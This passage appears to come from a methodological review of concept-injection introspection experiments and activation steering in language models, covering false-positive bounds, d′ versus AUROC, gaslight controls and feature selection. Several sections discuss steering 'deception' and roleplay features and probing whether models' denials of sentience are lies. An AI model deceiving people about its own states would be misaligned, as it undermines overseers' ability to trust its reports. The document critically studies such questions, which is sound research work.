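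The 14-billion-parameter Qwen is a fairer test because its starting points were nearly equal, at −25.1 and −25.5. Its average score was −0.35, and only 19 of 50 concepts moved the real question more than the factual ones. This result supports the post's sceptical conclusion better than the average over all 14 models does. Experimenters could create this match deliberately by choosing control questions that start at about the same logit difference as the real one. The choice of unit would then matter much less. *Latent Introspection* instead plots its comparison with control questions in three units: accuracy, change in probability and difference in logits.

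The logit test is also open to the objection that the post left the vector active during the answer. The test measures the model's preference before it writes anything, so its own earlier words couldn't have influenced it, but the vector could still have directly changed the yes and no logits. The post's result therefore doesn't carry over to *Latent Introspection*, where the vector is turned off before the model reads the question.

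### What zero false positives means

A model that gives no false positives in a handful of sham runs may still give them fairly often. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which for large *n* is close to 3/*n*.

| Experiment | False positives | One-sided 95% upper limit |
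|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Lindsey, each production model | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |

These limits don't undermine the best results, since 53.9% is far above 9.5%, but they do affect the weakest. Although Lederman and Mahowald report that detection was reliably above zero across the layers they tested, their lowest rates, 3.6% in Qwen and 4.3% in Llama, are each below the upper limit for that model's false positives. Zero was the wrong baseline for these rates, because the sham runs are not enough to distinguish detection from an occasional stray yes at those layers.

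Sham runs take little compute, so this is easy to fix. It would take 82 runs without a false positive to bring the limit below 3.6%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. With an open model, an experimenter can also calculate the probability that an answer starts with yes from the logits, without sampling, though this misses answers where the yes comes later.

### Why d′ and AUROC are better than a yes rate

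Extreme results in Ferrara's study show why a yes rate needs a comparison with sham runs. Mistral 7B reported a change in its computation in 94.9% of trials with an intervention, but also in 89.5% of sham runs. In both conditions, every usable answer from Qwen2.5-7B was that nothing had changed.

Both d′ and AUROC build that comparison in. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen trial with an injection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half:

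AUROC = P(injection score > sham score) + ½ P(injection score = sham score)

A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. If each trial can only be scored yes or no, the formula reduces to ½ + ½(detection rate − false positive rate), which equals the accuracy score in *Latent Introspection*.

d′ and AUROC can disagree badly when false positives are rare. Calculating d′ involves converting rates to standard deviations, which turns a rate of 0% into minus infinity, so researchers usually replace zero successes in *n* trials with half a success. Ferrara reports a d′ of 0.531 for Gemma 2 9B, based on 88 pairs of trials, but an AUROC of only 0.511. Two yes answers under intervention and none in the sham runs would produce both figures, in which case the d′ looks respectable mainly because of the half success substituted for zero.

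If a model detects 20% of injections and gives no false positives in 100 sham runs, the usual correction gives a d′ of 1.7. If the true false positive rate were 3%, the upper limit for that many runs, d′ would be 1.0, while AUROC would fall only from 0.60 to 0.585. AUROC is therefore more trustworthy than d′ when there are few or no false positives.

AUROC also works on graded scores, which can show a difference that is missing from the answers. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, so the AUROC of its answers was 0.5. But Ferrara also asked how confident it was, and its confidence averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 under an intervention, which separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647. Whether the model counts as having detected anything therefore depends on which reply the experimenter scores. However, the drop in confidence could be the same general weakening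 of firm answers that the test of 14 models found.

Ferrara found no yes-or-no report that reliably separated interventions from sham runs in any of the eight models, although a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for the task got 200 out of 200 trials right. This doesn't contradict the positive results in much larger models. Ferrara's interventions did not add a concept vector, and they took place while the model was working on an unrelated benchmark question.

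### Whether a correct yes shows self-knowledge

A model can pass every rule so far by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that its activations have been altered. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel test for this by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They don't alter the activations directly, but make the model's state unusual by opening the prompt with a long list of statements such as "You are obsessed with bread".

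They first gave each model two options, an injected thought or no injected thought. These are the shares of trials in which three of the five models chose the injected thought:

| Model | Nothing done | Injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The last column shows that Gemma reports an injection over four times as often when there is only text. Without that column, Gemma's results would look like a modest replication of Lindsey, with some detections and no false positives. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, the two models that best reproduced Lindsey's pattern, also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

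But neither of the two options describes a gaslight trial properly. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread might reasonably call this an injected thought. The fairer test offers a third option, that the researcher manipulated the prompt. Here are the answers of Llama 3.1 70B to one version of that test:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
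| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and the other researchers count this as a failure because the model attributes injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Another way to score it is to compare the rows. The model says "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a gaslight prompt. Counting only trials where it reported some interference, it blamed an injection in 52% of the real-injection trials and 38% of the gaslight trials, which is a weak separation. With the other wording, which the paper uses for its main results, the same model was near chance and mostly chose "injection".

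The last row is also strange because the model answered in 55% of trials that nothing had happened, even though the prompt contained a page of gaslight instructions, which take no self-knowledge to read. The model may not have understood the task, and that possibility makes its confusion about injections weaker evidence that it can't tell them from gaslight text.

#### How the settings were chosen

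The test also has forking paths. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers searched ten layers and five strengths, with 500 trials per setting spread over 32 concepts. They chose the setting at which the model detected injections most accurately and reran it with 250 new trials per concept. The new trials remove most of the luck from the search. Choosing the most accurate setting favours the models, so a failure there is more informative than a failure at an arbitrary setting.

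They also tried two prompts for each test, one written as an instruction and one as a conversation. The main results use the version that reproduced Lindsey's finding with two options, a rule that doesn't depend on how the models did with three. The appendix contains the other results. They report that every model and wording that passed the first test failed the second.

The search selected very early layers, such as layer 2 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a concept to the activations so close to the input is similar to adding a word to the text, which could make the two hard to distinguish. The search also included later layers, where detection was less accurate, but those layers might still be better for telling an injection from a prompt.

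#### Classifiers that see only the input

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also examines two experiments that count success differently. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues compute a label from the model's activations as it reads a sentence about someone's behaviour, such as telling a baby that they love her. They then show the model labelled sentences and ask it to predict the label of a new one. A correct prediction looks like evidence that the model can access its own activations.

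Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input to the first layer, before the model had computed anything. These classifiers matched or beat the model, when given the same number of examples, on labels derived from the main direction of variation in the activations. The researchers also took labels derived from a classifier of ethical violations and shuffled the original ethical judgements before training that classifier. The new labels still described a real direction in the activations but no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

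In the second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model predicts how strongly, on a three-level scale, it will hold a belief when the prompt contradicts it, for example by placing a famous building in the wrong city. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the true fact and 42% for the false one. A classifier that saw only two names, with no sign of a contradiction, was right 57% and 50% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because the classifier had 450 examples to learn from and the model had 30. Still, the classifier's results show that the labels are partly predictable without looking inside the model, so a correct prediction need not involve self-knowledge.

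#### The argument and the reply

Concept injection escapes that particular criticism, because the prompt is the same with and without an injection. The case against it runs as follows:

1. To introspect in the strong sense, a model needs an internal state that represents another of its internal states. It isn't enough for one state to affect the report.
2. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of them the model is reporting.
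3. When text makes the state unusual, models often report an injection, and they don't reliably separate the two when they have the option.
4. So correct answers in Lindsey's experiment are no evidence that models track changes to their activations in particular, and still less that they represent those changes as changes to themselves.

The second premise is hard to dispute. To support the first, the researchers imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. Such a rule could be very accurate, but few people would call it introspection. The third premise is the weakest, given how Llama handled the gaslight prompts.

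Lindsey could reply that his definition is functional and leaves the mechanism open. A model can meet his fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, just by registering that a thought was unusual in its context, and he suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. Under that definition, a model succeeds if it notices and reports an anomaly in its own processing, even if it can't tell where the anomaly came from. Lederman and Mahowald take a similar view of their content-agnostic detection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice that something is going on in their minds and then make up the details.

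Singh and the others concede much of this. They say that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally, and that they object only to the stronger reading suggested by phrases like "introspective awareness". They also accept that a genuine self-monitor might not know the source of what it notices, and that a model could pass their three-option test by recognising some superficial mark of an injection. Their test therefore addresses the narrower claim that the reports pick out injections in particular, and can't show whether a model introspects in their sense.

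The remaining dispute is partly about a word, but it also involves the factual question of whether an anomaly detector responds to the model's processing or only to text that doesn't fit. In the second case, an injected "bread" would register as if someone had written it. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence, and asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did well above chance at both, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. But Lindsey made the two requests in separate trials, so a model could succeed at each without knowing that the sentence came from the page and the concept from the experimenter.

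## The same choices when steering is used to change behaviour

Most steering research aims to change a model's behaviour rather than test its self-knowledge. Typical claims are that a vector controls honesty, or that suppressing a feature changes what a model says about its own experience. These claims depend on the layer, strength, prompt and success criterion, just as detection rates do. They also depend on which vector or feature the experimenter uses to represent honesty, and how much loss of fluency the experimenter accepts.

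### Choosing the vector or feature

An experimenter can get a vector for honesty in several ways. One is to take the difference between average activations on honest and dishonest answers. Another is to train a classifier to distinguish the two and steer with its weights. A third is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate the feature most.

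A convincing label is weak evidence that the feature matters to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly on the usual quality metrics to SAEs trained on real models.

Two features with different labels can also have the same effect. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a conversation in which the user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model can't do this, but by default it claimed that it had. When the researchers set a feature for internal conflict to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Someone who had tried only the internal-conflict feature could have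 concluded that internal conflict controls honesty.

Nor is the vector that best detects a concept the best one for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They tested how well each method recognised a concept in a text and how well it steered the model towards that concept:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
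|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Classifier weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first two methods detect concepts equally well, but the first steers more than twice as effectively as the second. Choosing SAE features by their detection scores greatly improves detection but slightly worsens steering. Prompting, here an instruction to include the concept placed before the request, beats every vector by a wide margin.

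When the behaviour is a self-report, the vector can also make the result circular. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) criticises an experiment that built its vector by subtracting activations on answers denying consciousness from activations on answers affirming it. Adding the vector made the model affirm consciousness more often. That increase shows that the report depends on an internal state that leads to such reports, but it doesn't show that the report depends on what it is about.

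The experimenter must also decide how to apply a feature. If *w* is its direction and *z* its current activation, the two usual methods are:

- adding: *h*′ = *h* + *α* · *w*
- clamping: *h*′ = *h* + (*α* − *z*) · *w*

Researchers may use "suppression" for both clamping a feature to zero and adding a negative multiple of it to the activations. Clamping sets the feature to *α* whatever its value was before, so clamping an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Adding a negative multiple of an inactive feature does change the activations, as if the feature had a negative value, which it never has in ordinary use.

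### How much fluency to give up

Stronger steering usually brings out more of the concept and damages everything else. *AxBench* scores the concept, the fluency of the answer and its relevance to the instruction from 0 to 2, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean gives 1.2 to an answer that scores 2 for the concept and 1 each for relevance and fluency. It gives zero to an answer that scores 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency. An ordinary average would give both answers 1.33. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice, but an experimenter who could tolerate clumsy text might weigh the three scores differently.

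As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the instruction score fell for every method. The concept score rose and then fell in earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in later ones. Anyone who measured only the concept score in a later layer would have concluded that stronger steering works better.

How far apart two methods appear also depends on whether the results are summarised by average score or by how often one method beats the other. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 45% higher on average than steering with SAE features, but did better on only 58.7% of concepts. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615 and the best steering method scored 0.543, yet they beat the SAE features almost equally often (82.5% and 81.8%).

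Lost fluency is easy to miss in studies of self-report, because a grader can count a one-word "yes" even if steering has left the model unable to write a coherent paragraph.

### Variation across inputs and models

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of a steering vector varied widely from one input to the next. An average effect can therefore hide inputs on which the vector does nothing, or the opposite of what was intended. For some concepts, part of the apparent effect came from spurious biases, such as a preference for a particular answer option. Several vectors also stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

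*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for warning signs in the data that go into the vector. An experimenter usually averages the differences between many pairs of activations, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. If *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i* and *v* the average, the measure is:

directional agreement = average of cos(*d*ᵢ, *v*)

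A value near 1 means that all the pairs point the same way. A low value means that the average describes few of the pairs well, and such vectors tended to steer less reliably. Vectors also worked better when the two kinds of activation formed clearly separate clusters. An experimenter can calculate both measures before steering and use them to choose a vector without looking at the outcome.

Results also depend on the choice of model. In *AxBench*, the score for prompting rose from about 0.7 in the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the scores for the steering methods rose little or fell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the size and even the direction of the effect in its deception experiments depended on where the experimenters had extracted the vector.

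*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*, shows how much the choice of feature can matter. Its SAE features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by matching them to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts rather than by relying on automatic labels. They also chose a separate strength for each feature and tested it on held-out instructions. They developed the method on one layer and seven forums, then checked it on another layer and four more forums.

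Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept. Better features are therefore a more likely explanation for most of the improvement. But *AxBench* tested steering towards every concept on its list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the output and then kept only the 50 best matches between features and topics. Their result shows what well-chosen features can do, while the *AxBench* result is closer to what a typical labelled feature does.

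### Deception features and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used steering to test whether models are playing a role when they claim to have experiences. If they are, amplifying features for roleplay and deception should produce more such claims. Instead, Llama 3.3 70B said it was conscious in 16% of trials when these features were amplified and in 96% when they were suppressed.

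#### Features and strengths

Berg and colleagues show six features from an SAE for this model and call them representative, but don't give a rule for picking them. Three have labels about deception, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and three are about pretending or roleplay. The researchers added each feature at 13 strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, the range in which they say such features are most stable, with ten runs per setting. For the headline figures, they drew two to four of the features at random in each trial and set them all between −0.6 and −0.4, or between +0.4 and +0.6. Each condition had 50 trials.

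The web page that Berg and colleagues made for the study gives the share of yes answers for the single features:

| Strength | Average | Lowest feature | Highest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 85% | 60% | 100% |
| −0.4 | 75% | 60% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 43% | 30% | 80% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| +0.2 | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| +0.4 | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| +0.6 | 10% | 0% | 30% |

The trend appears at more than one steering strength, and all six features show it when suppressed. This is much better evidence than the best result from a grid of settings. But the features have similar labels and may point in similar directions, so they are not six independent confirmations.

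The table also includes the unsteered model, which the comparison of 96% with 16% leaves out. Its answer was yes in 30% of runs, apparently three out of ten, so the 95% interval is 11% to 60%. Suppression clearly increased the claims. It is uncertain whether amplification reduced them, because 16% lies inside that interval. Amplifying the feature for "Characters pretending or feigning behavior" to +0.6 left the rate at 30%.

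#### Prompt and scoring

Berg and colleagues first prompted the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer as honestly, directly and authentically as possible. They tried five wordings of the first prompt on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, but without steering. The steering results come from one wording of the prompt and one of the question. Steering the features linked to deception might affect the answers less if the question did not ask for honesty.

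Another language model graded whether each answer reported an experience, but there was no score for fluency. The suppressed model gave clipped answers such as "Yes. This is. Now.", while the amplified one often wrote full sentences denying awareness. Unsteered Gemini models gave similarly clipped answers after the same prompt, so the style might not be a sign of damage from steering.

#### The controls they ran

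Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after three other prompts: one about the history of Rome, one about consciousness as a concept and one with no introduction. The model never claimed an experience, whether they suppressed or amplified the features. They take this as evidence that the effect is specific to self-reference.

This control has the same weakness as control questions with obvious answers. Going from 30% to 96% multiplies the odds of a yes by 56. If the model had a 0.01% chance of saying yes after one of the other prompts, the same increase in odds would raise that to only about 0.6%, and the 20 trials in that condition would have an 89% chance of producing no yes. The zeros rule out a steering effect that produces claims of experience whatever the prompt. They don't rule out one that multiplies the odds equally on the other prompts, if a yes was much less likely there to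 begin with.

Another worry was that suppressing the features undid the training that teaches models to avoid certain statements, including claims of consciousness. Berg and colleagues therefore steered the model on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. Ratings under suppression were between 1.00 and 1.35, which is evidence against suppression undoing this training in general. However, the toxicity rating did differ between conditions, at 1.00 under suppression and 2.05 under amplification.

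They also ran TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Truthfulness was 0.44 under suppression and 0.20 under amplification, and it was higher under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that interviewed Berg, titled the episode *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*. But the paper doesn't report a score for the unsteered model. If that score is 0.44 or higher, suppression did not make the model more truthful, and amplification may have lowered the score by damaging the model.

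### What critics and the experimenters have said since

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested whether models believe their own denials of sentience. They trained classifiers to detect from a model's activations whether the true answer to a question is yes, including when a prompt forced the model to answer falsely. They then asked models from three families about 50 general questions on consciousness. The models mostly denied being sentient, and the most reliable classifier gave no clear sign that they were lying.

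They also tried a self-referential prompt like the one in Berg's experiment. These are the average probabilities of a yes from Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that Berg and colleagues steered:

| Question about | Ordinary prompt | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22% | 45% |
| Language models in general | 18% | 34% |
| Humans | 96% | 62% |

Kaiser and Enderby note that a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states, account for much of the rise in the first row. Another possible explanation is that the prompt weakened firm answers of every kind, since it also made the model much less sure that humans are conscious (last row). A model whose answers are closer to 50% is easier to steer in either direction.

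The classifier has the same problem. Under the self-referential prompt, it estimated the model's belief in its own sentience at 22%, which looks like a sincere denial. But its estimate for belief in human sentience fell from 98% to 54%, so it may not work well after such a prompt. The choice of classifier matters too. For Qwen3-32B, two other classifiers gave less than a 50% chance of yes to the question of whether the model is *not* sentient, which could suggest an insincere denial. Kaiser and Enderby trusted them less because their readings followed the forced answers more closely and were less accurate on test questions. That is a good reason, but finding it required comparing results.

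They did not steer any model, so their study doesn't directly contradict Berg's. They suggest that suppressing the features may change what the model believes instead of stopping it from lying. One could test this by running a truth classifier while steering.

*The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a 2026 survey that Berg commented on in draft, argues that the result shows the model isn't just telling users what they want to hear. It concedes that suppression might instead bring out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model learned from human writing. A commenter on the essay *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* raises a similar objection, pointing out that nearly all the human authors in the training text believed they were conscious. The essay itself assumes that the result carries over to Claude, but admits that nobody has shown this and asks Anthropic to run the test.

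### Which control answers which worry

Amplifying and suppressing a feature partly control for each other. They disturb the model by similar amounts, so damage that depends only on the size of the disturbance would move the rate of yes answers the same way in both cases. But any direction that slightly favours yes answers will raise that rate when added and lower it when subtracted, whatever its label. Berg and colleagues report no test with random vectors or unrelated features that would show how often this happens.

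| Control | Worry it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Any disturbance of this size would do it | The random vectors may do less damage |
| Random vectors matched for damage | Any equally impaired model would answer this way | Another meaningful direction might do the same |
| Unrelated features at the same strengths | Any feature would do it | The label may still be wrong |
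| Held-out prompts | The effect depends on one wording | A side effect may appear under every wording |

Random vectors of equal length are the easiest control to pass. Llama 70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√8192, or 0.011. Almost none of a random vector therefore points along the directions that determine whether the model answers yes or no. Later layers may also dampen a random vector more than a direction the model uses. If steering with a deception vector changes the answers more than steering with random vectors does, this shows that the vector's direction matters, but not that the effect comes from deception.

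To match for damage, the experimenter measures how much steering with the feature harms the model's performance on an unrelated task, such as predicting ordinary text. They then raise the strength of each random vector until it does the same harm, and compare the self-reports. Ferrara used controls of this kind. The random vectors usually end up longer than the feature, so the experimenter can match length or damage but rarely both.

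Unrelated features are a harder test because the SAE learned them from the model's own activations. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compares its deception features with random groups of the same size from the same dictionary, using the same steering and scoring. The number of groups limits how low the p-value can go. With only six random directions, as in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, an effect larger than all six gives p = 1/7, or 0.14. Getting below the conventional 0.05 takes 20 groups. For Berg's experiment, 20 groups of two to four random features, each with 50 suppressed and 50 amplified trials, would require only 2,000 short answers.

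Passing such a test does not prove that the label is right. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* switched off the 200 features most closely tied to whether a model recognises the subject of a question. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of switching off 200 random features. But the model hallucinated more and did not get better at judging when to refuse.

To test on held-out prompts, the experimenter chooses the features and strengths on some questions and scores them on others, as *AxBench* does with its instructions. In Berg's case, the held-out questions could be new ways of asking about experience, including some that don't mention honesty.

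*The State of AI Consciousness Research* describes forthcoming work by Berg, with Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street of Google, that tests some rival features. When they amplified features for sincerity, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B in conversation began describing themselves as a shared consciousness. Features for sycophancy and agreeableness did not have this effect. That makes people-pleasing a less likely explanation, but sincerity features might also favour the earnest, confessional style in which people write about their inner lives.

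## When a search for the best setting is legitimate

Most of the positive results on self-knowledge come from settings that the experimenters found by searching. That isn't necessarily a fault. An audiologist also searches, turning up the volume until the patient responds, and nobody calls a hearing test fishing. For concept injection, the defence runs as follows:

1. The claim is only that models can sometimes report their internal states.
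2. One sound demonstration proves that something can happen.
3. So looking for the setting where it happens is elicitation (bringing out an ability the model already has), not fishing.

### What one demonstration proves

Lindsey does word his main claim this way. He writes that models "can sometimes accurately identify injection trials", and he ties the 20% to an appropriate layer and strength. That qualification tends to get lost. In the introduction to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a careful study of models that read images, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues write that the most capable Claude models detected and named about 20% of injected concepts. They don't mention the layer or strength, so a reader will take the figure for a general rate.

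Let *S*(*c*) be the success rate at setting *c*, and *N*(*c*) the rate at which something other than self-knowledge would produce the same answers. The claim that a model can use self-knowledge needs *S*(*c*) > *N*(*c*) at one setting. A claim about how often or how generally models do so needs results from all the settings, prompts and concepts it is meant to cover, not just the best setting. Ranking models by their best settings already goes beyond claiming that they can use self-knowledge.

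In the second premise, everything depends on the word "sound". Some patients press the button in silence, and a deaf patient may feel a loud, low tone through the headphones. The audiologist therefore needs silent trials, and some way to tell hearing from touch at the volume that worked. An injection experiment has to meet three similar conditions:

- The chosen setting works again on fresh trials.
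- The experimenters run every control at that setting, and none of them explains the result.
- The matched null, searched over the same settings, does not succeed as well at its own best one.

The last condition is needed because it matters whether the controls succeed at other settings, even if they fail at the chosen one. In the experiment with 1+1=3, only the results at other strengths showed that both of Mistral's answers were drifting towards yes.

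Lindsey's main result partly meets these conditions. The setting also worked with other words, but most of his control questions had answers too obvious to provide a strong null comparison.

### Calibration and confirmation

Experimenters usually guard against luck by splitting the data. They search the grid on one part, the calibration data, and fix the layer and strength. They then run that setting once on the other part, the confirmation data, and report the second score. In the earlier example, where a model succeeds by accident on 2% of trials, the best of 140 cells had a 92% chance of showing four or more successes in 50 trials. On 50 new trials, that cell has a 1.8% chance of doing so.

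The choice of what to split matters, because new trials with the old vectors guard only against luck in the sampling of answers. If the vector for "bread" happens to push the model towards answering yes, it will do so on every trial. Testing on new concepts addresses this, and a claim about more than one wording also requires testing on new prompts.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used separate sets of concepts to choose a setting and to test it. They showed six models a blank grey image and asked what the model saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. A model succeeded if it said yes, named the right concept as the thought, and did not claim to see that concept in the image. They searched seven layers and five injection strengths on 50 concepts, then tested the best combination on 100 others. Gemma 3 27B succeeded on 38% of the concepts used for the search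 and 33% of those used for the test. Chance could easily produce a five-point drop in samples of this size, so the search inflated the score little, if at all.

They also ran their controls at the chosen setting:

| What Gemma had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Report an injected concept | Says yes in 44.7% of trials, gives the exact word in 31.3% |
| Answer the same questions with no injection | Says yes in 3 of 972 trials |
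| Answer the same questions with a random vector | Says yes in none of 150 trials |
| Give the first word that comes to mind, with a concept injected | Gives the concept in 3.3% of trials |
| Answer unrelated questions whose right answer is no, with a concept injected | Says yes to none of 100 |

The first-word control is the most informative, because an injection that merely made the concept more likely to appear in the output should have made it appear in that control too.

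However, the researchers did not search for the best setting for any of the controls. When they injected random vectors at the tokens that represent the image, at four times the relative strength, Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials, slightly more than with concept vectors at their best setting. If the study had counted only detections and had also used the best setting for random vectors, the gap between the two kinds of vector would have disappeared. The correct names are harder to explain away, because a random vector has no concept to name. But the first-word control might also have done better at another strength. When the researchers doubled the strength, Gemma claimed to see the injected concept in the blank image in 51% of trials, so the concept was clearly appearing more readily in its answers.

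Four of the other five models named the concept less often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind. The fifth, LLaVA, didn't follow the first-word instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% in the first-word control. So the study supports a "can" claim about one model, not about models in general.

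A smaller data set can be split so that each part is used in turn for choosing the setting and for testing it. Rubin and colleagues chose the layer and strength on two of their three sets of trials, scored that choice on the third, and repeated this until each set had served as the test. For the finished Olmo 3, they chose the same setting in all three rounds. They warn that the three scores share data, so the spread between them does not represent the uncertainty of three independent experiments.

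### Keeping only the concepts that work

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, separates tuning data from test data more strictly than most studies, but the researchers also selected their concepts. In their task, the model reads ten numbered words and says which one received an injection, or answers "none". The researchers chose the injection layer and strength with 1,000 common words and set those words aside. They then gave each remaining English word in the model's vocabulary 30 injections. They gave the best 3,000 words 300 injections each and kept the top 300. For the final test, they used 100 of these with new lists of numbered words.

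| Model | 100 of the top 300 concepts | 100 of the bottom 300 in the second round | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The 84.2% rate is for concepts that the researchers kept because Gemma could locate them. Even the words in the middle column had survived the first round, so a typical word may do worse. The researchers disclose this screening, and it makes sense for their purpose, since they wanted concepts that reliably produce the behaviour so that they could study the mechanism. The chosen concepts also kept working in new prompts, which supports the claim that models can locate some injected concepts. But these are the concepts they locate best, so the result doesn't support the same claim about injected concepts in general.

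The random vectors had no such advantage. The researchers drew 600, discarded none, and tested them at the layer and strength that suited the concept vectors. To build a matched null, they would need to screen random vectors through the same two rounds and then test the survivors. For Gemma this would probably change little. Its rate rounds to 0.00% of 180,000 trials, which means at most eight correct answers, so even the best random vector was right in at most eight of its 300 trials.

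For Llama it could matter more, since an average of 6.7% may include a few random vectors that do far better. Llama also named a position in 30% of prompts with no injection, and in 87% when the researchers shuffled the numbers. Random vectors are not always hard to locate. When Rubin and colleagues injected vectors at layer 6 of Olmo 3, the model located random vectors 32.6% of the time and concepts 42.8% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing, though it did not have the option of answering "none".

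### From eliciting to teaching

An experimenter who is allowed to change the layer, the strength and the prompt might also change the model's weights. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injections, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. It named the concept in 71.2% of trials, and none of the seven models gave a false positive on clean inputs.

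This is strong evidence that models can learn to detect injections, but not that Qwen could do so before training. Calling the training "elicitation" would blur that difference. The learned ability was also narrow. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by several other methods and tested Gemma 2 9B on them. Gemma detected 91% of vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine of 0.86), but only 1% of those with a cosine of 0.29, and no random ones. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

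The choice of layer mattered even here. Training Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through its layers produced a model that reported an injection on every clean input. Most layers from halfway up worked well.

### When a search finds nothing

A claim that a model can't do something covers every setting, so testing only one badly chosen setting can lead to a false conclusion. Gemma 3 27B named a third of the new concepts at layer 37 but had no successes at layer 21. It also had none at layer 37 when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about the injection before asking about the image.

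They then tested whether the concept was still available to the model under the reordered prompt. Using only trials with an injection, they computed the difference in activations between those where the model leaned towards yes and those where it leaned towards no. When they added this vector at layer 45 and tested concepts that had not been used to compute it, successes rose from none to 38.7%. The vector was the same for every concept, so it could not have supplied the names. Gemma must have had the information and failed to report it. Under the original prompt, though, the same vector mostly produced false alarms, in up to 83% of trials, so adding such a vector does not reliably fix missed reports across prompts.

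#### A large negative result

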